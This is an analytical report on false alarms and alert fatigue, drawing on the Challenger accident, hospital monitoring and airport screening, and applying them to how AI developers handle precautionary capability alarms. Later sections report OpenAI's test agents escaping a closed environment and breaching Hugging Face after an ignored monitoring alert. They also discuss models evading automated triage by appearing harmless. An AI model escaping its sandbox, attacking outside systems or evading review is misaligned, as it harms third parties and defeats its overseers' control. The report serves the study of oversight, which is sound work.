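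The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. O-rings had eroded on earlier flights, though the design did not allow for any erosion. The damage was in effect an alarm, but it looked like a false one because those flights landed safely.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls what followed the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually accept departures from what they once considered safe. In *System Effects*, she describes three patterns that misled the engineers. Sometimes a flight with little or no damage followed one with damage, so they thought they had fixed the problem. Sometimes the damage was outside the accepted range, but the circumstances were so unusual that they didn't expect it to happen again. And once damage became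 frequent, they took it as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

NASA had a formal review before each launch, with four tiers and open debate. Vaughan found that this review ratified the decisions to keep flying, because senior officials relied on the project groups' analysis. An outside safety panel was more independent but inspected too rarely. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting damage from foam in much the same way.

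The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated Challenger, compared NASA's reliance on earlier flights to Russian roulette in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Surviving the first shot, he argued, is little comfort for the next. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan as disagreeing, on the grounds that nobody was playing Russian roulette because their analysis and the safe returns had convinced them that it was safe to fly. Feynman's logic is right, but Vaughan is probably right about what the people involved believed. If so, telling reviewers to be honest and careful won't prevent the same mistake, since NASA's engineers thought they were being both.

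NASA placed more confidence in the shuttle's flight record than the record could support. According to Feynman, estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The shuttle had flown 24 times without such a loss. A record that good had a 79% chance of occurring if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were. Someone who began by considering the two estimates equally likely should have become only 56% confident in the managers' estimate.

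### Rules for changing a threshold

**The criteria should be fixed beforehand.** Feynman describes how NASA loosened its standard for cracks in the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines. The original rule was to test parts for twice as long as they would have to run. NASA later set the limit at a running time by which cracks had already appeared. Finally, some argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

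To avoid this, a developer should write down what makes an alarm true, false or unresolved, and what evidence would justify a new threshold, before it sees the results. It should compare each proposed change with both the original threshold and the current one, since five small increases can add up to one that nobody would have approved. Google's policy allows it to update an alert threshold after a reassuring review, and rules like these would make such updates safer.

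**Only resolved alarms should count as evidence about the threshold.** In December 1985 the contractor that built the boosters asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the search for a solution continued. When the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident asked an engineer why he had requested this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." The system listed the problem as closed five days before the launch, so it didn't come up as an open constraint at the final review. NASA managers called the entry an error. A developer could make the same mistake by marking old alarms as false to clear a backlog.

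**Before changing the threshold, the developer should require a minimum number of alarms that bear on the change.** For a move from the middle threshold to the strict one, the only relevant alarms are those the strict threshold would not have raised. There are about 16 of these a year, and 4.9% should be true. Starting from Beta(1, 9), the developer would need 91 false ones in a row before its estimate of the share that are true fell below 1%, which would take about five and a half years. A small review programme therefore can't learn much about its threshold from its own alarms, and should rely mainly on test data and the consequences of each type of error.

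**A sequential test is appropriate if managers will look at the results as they arrive.** A manager who checks for a bad run after every alarm will eventually find one. A sequential test limits the risk of a wrong conclusion no matter how often the manager checks. Suppose the developer wants to know whether 5% of the relevant alarms are true, as designed, or only 1%. It starts a score at 1 and multiplies it by 0.99 ÷ 0.95 after each false alarm and by 0.01 ÷ 0.05 after each true one. The score is how many times more likely the record would be if the rate were 1% than if it were 5%.

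The developer could raise the threshold if the score reaches 100 and keep it if the score falls to 1/20. If 5% of alarms are true, the chance of the score ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, however often the developer checks it. Reaching 100 would take 112 false alarms with no true ones, and each true alarm would cancel about 39 false ones. Two true alarms at the start would be enough to keep the threshold. The test deliberately makes raising the threshold harder than keeping it, because a miss is much worse than an unnecessary review. If reviewers are already responding less to alarms, though, the developer may have to act before the test is finished.

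**Reviewers should include some cases that raised no alarm.** On the night before the Challenger launch, managers looked only at the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern in their temperatures. The commission that investigated the accident included the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage would have been about 0.3%.

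The hypothetical developer could review 20 randomly chosen versions a year from those that raised no alarm. If its test works as designed, the developer will probably find nothing, because only about one such version in 440 is hazardous. But if the test's hit rate is really 9%, the developer has an 87% chance of finding at least one hazard within five years. It could learn faster by choosing more of the versions that scored just below the threshold, as long as it weights the results. If it reviews half of the versions in that group and one in 20 of the rest, it would count each hazard it finds in that group as two and each hazard it finds among the rest as 20.

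## What besides the threshold can limit the damage from false alarms?

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A developer can also leave the threshold alone and change who looks at an alarm first, what information the alarm includes, and how reviewers stay in practice. For example, OpenAI already runs automated tests before deep dives and has automated investigators sort the flags from its monitoring system. Most of the other measures come from hospitals, airports, emergency warning and simulated factories. The experiments on them used students, drivers and patients rather than teams that review AI systems, so they are better evidence of how a measure works than of how much it would help such a team.

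### A cheap check before the full review

Even a crude second look can remove many harmless cases before anyone spends weeks on them. At the middle threshold, the hypothetical developer gets 19.6 false alarms and 3.6 true ones a year. Suppose an experienced tester spends half a day on each alarm, clears 80% of the false ones and wrongly clears 5% of the true ones. About 3.9 false alarms and 3.4 true ones then go to full review. This cuts the number of full reviews from 23.2 a year to 7.3, nearly half of which concern a real hazard. Missed hazards rise from 0.40 to 0.58 a year.

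If a miss is as bad as 100 reviews, the check leaves the developer slightly worse off, because it saves about 16 reviews but adds misses equivalent to 18, even before counting the tester's time. If each check takes a tenth as much time as a review, the developer gains only when a miss is less than about 75 times as bad as a review.

The result changes if fewer false alarms make reviewers more attentive. Suppose they catch 85% of flagged hazards when 16% of alarms are true, and 95% when nearly half are. They then stop 3.25 hazards a year with the check and 3.06 without it, even though the check discards 5% of true alarms. With that loss, the catch rate has to rise from 85% to about 90% for the check to increase the number of hazards stopped.

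The developer can also use the time it saves to lower the threshold. The table assumes again that reviewers catch everything they examine, that a miss costs 100 and that a check costs 0.1:

| Arrangement | Full reviews a year | Share of reviews that concern a real hazard | Misses a year | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle threshold, no check | 23.2 | 16% | 0.40 | 63 |
| Middle threshold with check | 7.3 | 47% | 0.58 | 68 |
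| Lax threshold, no check | 82.3 | 4.8% | 0.08 | 90 |
| Lax threshold with check | 19.4 | 19% | 0.28 | **55** |

The lax threshold with a check needs fewer full reviews and misses fewer hazards than the middle threshold alone. A short check is therefore most useful for making a more sensitive alarm practical. But a hazard that only just sets off the quick test may also be hard to spot in half a day, so the check might wrongly dismiss more than 5% of the true alarms that the lax threshold adds.

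### Graded alarms

A yes-or-no alarm sounds the same whether the signal barely crosses the threshold or far exceeds it. In 1988, Sorkin and colleagues proposed the *likelihood alarm*, which has several levels, each with its own precision. The person responding can save their effort for the alarms most likely to be true.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared a yes-or-no alarm with a graded one, using 60 people in a simulated chemical plant much like the one in Manzey and colleagues' experiments. The yes-or-no alarm was true 43% of the time. The graded version sounded in the same cases but split them into "alarms", 88% of which were true, and "warnings", 29% of which were true. When participants couldn't check, they acted on about 70% of the yes-or-no alarms. With the graded version, they acted on 99% of alarms and 31% of warnings.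 They made fewer wrong decisions and got more of their other work done.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, then tried a third alert level with 44 students, who again couldn't check. Each system sounded for 68 of 100 containers:

| System | Alert level | Times it sounded | Share true | Times students acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
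| **Yes or no** | Alarm | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| **Two levels** | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Warning | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| **Three levels** | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Higher warning | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Lower warning | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two alert levels than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, while the number of faulty containers they missed didn't change significantly. If they couldn't tell true alerts from false ones within a level, their responses imply they repaired about 16, 18 and 20, respectively, of the 29 faulty containers each system flagged. With about 15 students per group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference of that size.

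Students with three levels treated the lowest almost like silence. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that they may have treated the system as a yes-or-no alarm with a higher threshold, in which case the extra levels contributed little. The table's figures support this. A plain alarm covering only the top two levels would have sounded 34 times, about 23 of them correctly. Students who answered every alarm would have repaired more faulty containers than the students with three levels did.

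When hazards are rare and severe, ignoring the lowest-level alarms is a serious problem. If the hypothetical developer split its middle-threshold alarms at the strict threshold, it would get about 6.7 high-level alarms a year, 42% of them true, and 16.5 low-level alarms, 4.9% of them true. If reviewers ignored the low-level alarms, misses would triple from 0.4 to 1.2 a year, the same number as under the strict threshold.

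The developer can prevent this by requiring a set response to each alarm level, such as a full review for high-level alarms and a half-day check for low-level ones. With the same check as before, this policy results in 10.6 full reviews and 0.44 misses a year, at a total cost of 56. That is almost as good as the lax threshold with a check, but the tester examines 16.5 versions a year instead of 82.

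Experiments give some support for combining levels with checks. When Wiczorek and Manzey let participants check alerts, those with the yes-or-no alarm checked 92% of them, and their other work suffered. Those with the graded version checked 92% of warnings but only 37% of alarms, and acted on the rest directly. Their other work didn't suffer. However, *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, by Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, found no advantage for graded alarms once checking became more demanding. A developer whose only way to check an alarm is a full review may not get the same benefit.

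Graded alerts may also help drivers. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a simulator experiment in which distracted drivers responded inappropriately to fewer unnecessary warnings with graded alerts than with single-stage ones, and trusted the graded alerts more. The paper cautions that this may not hold for attentive drivers or more ambiguous hazards.

### Showing the evidence with the alarm

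If an alarm comes with the transcript that triggered it, the scores of similar harmless models and the previous version's answers, reviewers can judge it for themselves instead of having to trust a bare score. When they can quickly see why an alarm sounded, they have less need to rely on how often earlier ones were false.

The plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues are the best test of this idea. Many students with imprecise alarms ignored almost all of them when they couldn't check, but few did once they could open a display of the container's true state. With the display, only two of the 32 students whose alarms had 10% or 30% precision ignored more than half of them in the second part of the experiment. Even when checks took longer, only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of the alarms. Manzey and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bustamante in which such evidence helped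 people separate true alarms from false ones at a precision of 18%, close to the hypothetical developer's 16%.

The remedy took extra time because students with the least precise alarms kept checking nearly all of them, which Manzey and colleagues call a sort of over-checking. For a developer that loses far more from a missed problem than from an unnecessary review, checking too much is better than checking too little. A heavier workload also made the remedy less effective, so a team that adds evidence to its alarms but takes on more work may see no benefit.

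The display in the experiment was never wrong, so the result is optimistic when applied to AI models. A transcript may show only part of what a model did, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted. Reviewers who read a reassuring transcript could close a true alarm with more confidence than if they had seen only a score. The evidence should therefore help reviewers start a review well, but it shouldn't be enough by itself to cancel one.

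When no such evidence exists and misses are much worse than false alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommend binding rules to respond to every alarm, like those pilots follow when a collision-avoidance system tells them to climb or descend. A mandatory trigger for precautionary review similarly ensures that the review starts, but reviewers may still not concentrate.

### Explaining a false alarm afterwards

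People may tolerate a false alarm better if they know what caused it, because they can then attribute it to a particular weakness that someone can fix or allow for, instead of doubting the whole system. *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Mackie's briefing note on emergency warnings, recommends telling the public why false alarms occur, what forecasters don't know and how uncertain each warning is. It also says that giving people information after the event can make them more willing to accept repeated false alarms.

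There is little evidence for the recommendation to explain false alarms. The note cites no study or figure for its claim that people usually keep responding when they understand why an alarm was false. It cites Simmons and Sutter for the related idea that false alarms can educate the public, but their study of tornado casualties didn't compare explained false alarms with unexplained ones. In the closest experiment, Bolton and Katok explained the rule behind the advice participants received, rather than the cause of each mistake, and the explanation had little effect.

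A developer could still reasonably adopt the practice, because writing one-page accounts of about 20 false alarms a year would take only a few days in total. The accounts would also help the people who maintain the test. If eight of the 20 came from one question that harmless models often answer alarmingly, rewriting that question could remove 40% of the false alarms.

An explanation can be too reassuring, though, as NASA's explanations of its damaged O-rings were. A developer can guard against this by asking for a prediction along with the explanation. For example, if a faulty question caused the alarm, the same model should pass once someone corrects the question. If it doesn't, the alarm remains unresolved.

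### Limits fitted to each case

Applying a single limit to very different cases also causes false alarms in hospitals, and may do the same for a developer. A pulse of 48 may be normal for a trained runner but a bad sign in someone else. Staff can set a lower limit for the runner to prevent repeated false alarms without changing anyone else's protection.

*Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (Arora, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which a minority of patients produced most of the alarms. In one, a quarter of monitored patients produced two-thirds of all alarms, and in another, 2% of patients produced 77% of the false alarms about irregular heartbeats. When false alarms are this concentrated, adjusting the alarm limits for a few patients can prevent many of them.

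The review reports several large reductions:

| Change | Reported reduction |
|---|---|
| Personalised settings and manually set limits | 43% fewer false alarms |
| Heart-rate limits of 45 and 130, with alarms that reset themselves | 89% fewer alarms per week |
| Limits specific to a cardiac procedure | 80% fewer false alarms |

These percentages measure how many alarms were removed, but not how many emergencies were missed. The 89% is the hardest to interpret because it includes true alarms as well as false ones, and switching off the monitor would cut that total by 100%. The 43% is the most relevant to individual limits, but without a count of missed emergencies we can't tell whether patients were as safe as before.

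AI models also pose a problem that the runner doesn't, because what sets off their false alarms can be part of what makes them dangerous. Suppose 40 of the hypothetical developer's harmless versions each year are for biology research, and they cause 12 of its 19.6 false alarms because they score well on biology questions. Raising the threshold for this group until only 5% of its harmless versions set off an alarm would remove ten false alarms a year. But knowledge of biology can make a model dangerous, so the group may contain more than its share of hazards. If it contains two of the four hazardous versions, and the higher threshold reduces the group's hit rate from 90% to 60%, the developer saves ten reviews but misses 0.6 more hazards, which is as bad as 60 extra reviews.

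A separate limit is justified when a group scores high for reasons unrelated to the hazard, such as answering in an unusual format. If the group scores high because it is more capable, its base rate is probably higher, so its threshold should be lower under the likelihood-ratio rule. Google compares each updated model with the last version it fully assessed, which is a safer form of individual limit because it measures change against the model's own history. However, a model can still change a lot through small steps if someone moves the baseline without a full assessment.

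### Planted test cases

Reviewers who almost never see a real hazard get out of practice, and nobody can tell how many hazards they would catch. Airport baggage screening addresses both problems with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners get practice and soon learn whether they spotted the fake weapons, and managers can measure the catch rate. The insertions also make targets less rare, which should help because people miss a larger share of targets when they seldom appear.

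The hypothetical developer could plant one hazardous model a month among its alarms. About 15.6 of the 35.2 cases flagged each year would then be real or planted hazards. That would raise the share of hazards from 16% to 44%, about the same as at the strict threshold, without causing the developer to miss any more of them. If a miss is as bad as 100 reviews, the planted cases would be worth the 12 extra reviews a year if they raised the catch rate by a little over three percentage points, not counting the work of making them.

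Measuring the catch rate would take longer. If reviewers caught 10 of the 12 planted hazards in the first year, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 98%. After four years at the same rate, with 40 of 48 caught, the interval would run from about 70% to 92%. A small team could detect a collapse in attention this way but probably not a gradual decline.

Planted cases would be harder to make for models than for baggage. Baggage screeners can be tested with harmless pictures of guns, but a model with a dangerous ability is itself dangerous, and the developer would have to guard it as carefully as a real hazard. The developer could instead train a copy of a harmless model to show, or hide, a safe stand-in for the dangerous ability. But reviewers might learn to recognise the stand-ins, and the measured catch rate would then be higher than the rate for real hazards. People who design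 planted cases also tend to plant the hazards they have already thought of.

Secrecy creates another difficulty, because a test case announced in advance, as an evacuation drill may be, would measure nothing. The developer could tell reviewers that some cases are planted without telling them which. One person outside the team would keep the list and step in before anyone delayed a product or alerted the authorities over a planted case. Even then, a reviewer who finds something alarming may think it is probably a test and respond less urgently. Baggage screeners decide in seconds, so their experience can't show how often that would happen in a review that lasts weeks.

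### Automated triage by AI

An AI program can do the first check, at volumes no team of people could handle. It scores or investigates each alarm, closes those it classifies as harmless and passes on the rest. Security centres place much of their hope in this approach, and OpenAI's automated investigators do similar work on flags from its own models.

The number of alarms a program removes is a poor measure of its success. Suppose a security centre gets 100,000 alerts a day, ten of them linked to real attacks (the 0.01% rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite for one large operation). A program that removes 90% of alerts and wrongly closes 5% of the true ones leaves analysts with about 10,000 a day, but it also hides a true alert every two days on average. Analysts would notice the lighter workload at once but might never learn about the hidden alerts.

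The survey by Ndichu and colleagues recommends a better measure: how much of the queue a program removes at a fixed miss rate. It also recommends training each program on older alerts and testing it on newer ones, choosing a cautious setting, and reporting how performance declines over time. The survey found few field tests. The strongest class, peer-reviewed trials with analysts taking part, includes work by Ban, one of the survey's authors, but colleagues without a conflict of interest graded the authors' studies. Another class mixes preprints with tests by vendors, including a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot.

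A program that suppresses false alarms may also suppress true ones, and a test that includes only false alarms can't detect this error. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) describes a program that sorts alarms from patients monitored at home. The program suppressed 82 of 98 false alarms, or about 84%. But all 98 cases were synthetic, and every one was a false alarm, so a program that suppressed everything would have scored 100%. Two of the three authors also list a company, YouDiagnose, as an affiliation, and the clinical rules they tested are proprietary. Misro and colleagues present the result as a demonstration of feasibility rather than evidence of clinical performance, and they plan to test the program on 200 real cases.

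For rare hazards, it would be hard to collect enough true alarms for even a sound test. By the Rule of Three, a program would have to forward 60 true alarms without losing any before its owner could be 95% confident that it loses no more than 5%. The hypothetical developer gets 3.6 true alarms a year, so collecting 60 would take almost 17 years. Planted cases are more useful with a program than with human reviewers, because a program doesn't get tired or suspicious. The developer could run 60 planted cases through the program in a day and repeat the test after every change.

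The planted cases would have to include models that try to look harmless. Ndichu and colleagues list resistance to deliberate evasion among the persistent gaps in research on alert screening, and an AI model under review could try to evade the screening. If the program that sorts the alarms comes from the same family as the model under review, it may also share that model's blind spots. The developer should therefore send human reviewers a random sample of the alarms the program closes, including some it closed with high confidence.

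## What has happened when AI developers raised precautionary alarms?

When AI developers have warned that a model might be dangerous, they have usually added safeguards immediately, without settling whether the danger was real. Of the seven alarms described here, all from 2025 and 2026, the developer later confirmed one, and nobody appears to have clearly refuted any of the others.

In two cases at OpenAI, people saw a warning before harm occurred. OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems less than two weeks after a monitoring tool raised an alert, and a user whose messages OpenAI staff had reviewed later killed eight people.

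### Biology: safeguards before proof

Anthropic decided to be cautious about Claude Opus 4 before it knew how dangerous the model would be. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was well short of the capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but had improved on some tasks that stand in for weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to give its next frontier model stronger protections, whether or not it had established that they were needed. It wanted the protections ready in time and expected to improve them through use.

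The tests gave Anthropic more reason for concern. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers found it fundamentally different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic also tested Claude Sonnet 4, which improved much less and did not approach the threshold, so the tests at least distinguished the two models. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed stronger protection, so it released the model in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which adds safeguards against misuse and theft. It kept testing to find out whether those safeguards were necessary.

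The main safeguard against misuse was AI classifiers that monitored users' requests and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests and to require moderately more computing. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

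An early alarm was easier to justify here than in the 1976 swine flu case because Anthropic can undo most of these measures, for example by switching off a classifier, whereas a vaccination cannot be reversed. However, a temporary safeguard risks becoming permanent because nobody can prove that it is unnecessary.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the launch as High for biological and chemical weapons, although the *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for High.

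One outside reviewer, ailabwatch, judged in *ChatGPT Agent* that the system performed much like earlier OpenAI models such as o3. If so, OpenAI may have raised the alarm because it had become more cautious or because the new tools worried it, rather than because test scores had jumped.

Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards OpenAI attached to the rating included systems that flag potentially unsafe requests for expert review. One alarm about a model can therefore lead to a continuing stream of smaller alarms about its users, most of which will probably be false.

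OpenAI soon treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High too, again without definitive evidence, according to the model's system card. If every new model gets the same precautionary rating, the safeguards stay on, but the rating no longer helps anyone decide which models to examine more closely.

### What a laboratory trial can say about the biology alarms

The best public test of what novices can do with AI in a laboratory came seven months after the ChatGPT agent alarm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of the participants could use the internet, but only a randomly chosen half could also use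 AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main outcome was far from statistically significant. The difference in growing cells was significant among regular attenders but fell just short of significance for the whole group. People with AI also got further through the work, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

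The trial by Hong and colleagues does not show that the 2025 alarms were false, because only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. That split is about 2.4 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled a novice's odds of success. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should still put the chance of a doubling at about 30%. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. With success this rare, a trial would need roughly 900 people to have a 90% chance of detecting one.

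The trial also measured something different from what the developers feared. Anthropic's threshold concerns whether a model significantly helps people with basic technical training obtain, make or use a weapon, and OpenAI's concerns whether it meaningfully helps a novice cause severe harm. Neither company says how large an increase in the chance of success would count. Hong and colleagues left out some of the work a real attacker would face, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified other parts. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

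Opus 4 was available throughout the study with its safety classifiers switched off, which is the right condition for testing whether its underlying ability was dangerous. But participants could switch between models, so the result reflects all the available models together, not Opus 4 alone. ChatGPT agent was not included, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks.

The trial weakens the case for the alarms. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the share that did. They had expected 12% of the other group to do so. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and those who used AI found it less helpful as the weeks went on. High scores on stand-in tasks therefore probably overstated how much the models of mid-2025 could help a beginner with lab work. This makes it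 less likely that the hazard was present, but the trial does not show that it was too unlikely to justify safeguards of moderate cost.

The absence of a known attack can't settle the question either, because the developers switched on their safeguards at launch.

### Cybersecurity: alarms that are easier to confirm

In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cybersecurity, although Google judged the model to be still below the critical level. Google's alerts are meant to go off early, so being below that level doesn't make the alert false. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High for cybersecurity. According to the model's system card, this was a precaution and the company's first launch with that rating.

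GPT-6 Astra is the only model in this group whose alarm the developer later confirmed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was then unreleased. Reuters reported that the company paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. This is close to how a precautionary trigger is meant to work, because the company limited exposure to a possible risk while it investigated. However, OpenAI both raised the alarm and confirmed it, so the confirmation is not independent.

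Cyber alarms are easier to resolve than biological ones because testers can safely let a model attack a simulated network, but they can't let a novice try to make a dangerous pathogen. Even in cybersecurity, though, confirming an alarm is much easier than refuting it. If a model carries out an attack, it has the ability, but if it fails, the testers may have used the wrong prompts or tools.

This asymmetry makes the developers' record hard to interpret. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research brings the number of alarms to seven, counting GPT-5. Anthropic based that declaration on the progress it expected, so only later events can confirm it. One alarm has been confirmed and six are unresolved, so the false-alarm ratio could be anywhere from zero to six in seven. The record also includes only alarms that developers chose to announce. It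 would omit signals that reviewers investigated and quietly dismissed, which are probably the ones most likely to have been false.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking ability in July 2026 when they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates in the table come from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which all draw on OpenAI's own account.

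| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees models reaching the open internet from a closed test environment |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, but the evaluation continues |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | Another monitoring alert sounds at OpenAI |
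| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. People at the company therefore saw at least some of the warnings and did not act on them in time. It is much less clear that anyone discounted them because earlier alerts had been false. Staff might have ignored the June alert for that reason, but they might also have been slow to investigate, unsure who was responsible, or convinced that odd behaviour was normal in a hacking test. The dates fit all of these explanations, so the breach isn't evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

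METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, carried out an outside investigation, but it offers little help on this point. They examined the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*), and the May and June warnings came before that.

OpenAI responded much faster to the July alert, tracing the activity to its own agents within a day. But Hugging Face had already disclosed a breach, which gave the investigators good reason to take an alert seriously. The people who saw the June alert had no such disclosure to go on. To judge whether they were careless, an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI had received that month and how many were false alarms. The failure to stop looks much worse if the June alert was one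 of three than if it was one of 3,000.

The June alert was a true alarm because agents were already exploiting security flaws to escape their test environments, even though the main attack did not begin for another 11 days.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has since changed its rules so that unresolved problems automatically pause the work. The June evaluation continued by default, but under the new rule it would have stopped. This is a strong protection against inattention, but it makes each false alarm more disruptive, and staff who want to get back to work will be tempted to close alerts quickly. OpenAI also ran an automated reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. That result is encouraging, but it comes from an attack OpenAI already knew about, and the reviewer's false-alarm rate on ordinary work will determine whether people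 keep taking its alerts seriously.

### The account that OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI confirmed that it had identified the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the Canadian police, but decided that the case did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

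Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays an account in the Wall Street Journal, reports that automated systems flagged conversations about gun violence and that about a dozen employees examined them. Some thought the police should know, while others doubted that the case met the standard. The company's leadership decided against a report. If this account is right, the alarm worked and employees considered the case carefully, so alert fatigue doesn't explain the outcome. The case met the threshold for a review but not the much higher one for telling the police.

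*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits from some on the victims' side alleging that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. If the allegation is true, a better threshold would not have helped, because the people applying it had other priorities. Outsiders can't easily check the allegation. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, and the provincial attorney general has complained that the company would not give the province the shooter's messages, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

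OpenAI later told Canadian ministers that it had made its threshold more flexible, because a user may not reveal the target, method and timing of an attack to a chatbot. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company said it would now refer the account and had made the change "several months ago", but did not give Global News an exact date. If the change came before the attack, OpenAI already had a rule that would have led it to refer the account, but had not applied it to this old case. A developer that lowers a threshold should review past cases that fell between the old level and the new one.

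The ban was also a weak safeguard. OpenAI found a second account linked to the attacker, but only after the police had named her. Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the killings. Local police had already visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and once temporarily removed guns.

A lower threshold also harms people who were never going to hurt anyone. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warns that lower, mandatory reporting standards could damage privacy, and compares them to asking Google to monitor emails. OpenAI has said that police contact can cause distress when the evidence is weak.

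OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, more than two a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It gave no baseline, so the figure doesn't show whether referrals rose after the threshold changed. The figure also doesn't show how many referrals were useful. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI makes 800 referrals a year and one of them prevents an attack. About 99.9% would be needless, but the policy would still be worthwhile if an attack is more than 800 times as bad as the average referral. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months (Engadget, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*).

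### Alerts that may not have sounded

ChatGPT can alert parents when a teenager with a linked account uses it in risky ways. A dispute from October 2026 concerns whether it failed to send some of these alerts. Researchers for Common Sense Media, an American organisation that assesses media and technology for children, posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts and spent up to an hour discussing suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The linked parent accounts received only a handful of alerts, according to the Los Angeles Times article *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026).

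The researchers had in effect planted test cases, which is one of the few ways to find misses. OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. If so, someone would have to repeat the study with the controls confirmed as active. Even then, a dozen or so accounts could give only a rough estimate of the hit rate, and would not show how often parents get alerts for harmless conversations.

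### Has anyone measured alert fatigue in developers' review teams?

No published study appears to have measured alert fatigue, or the cry-wolf effect, in the teams that review alarms at AI developers. The cases above are not a substitute, because they don't show how individual reviewers' responses changed as alerts accumulated.

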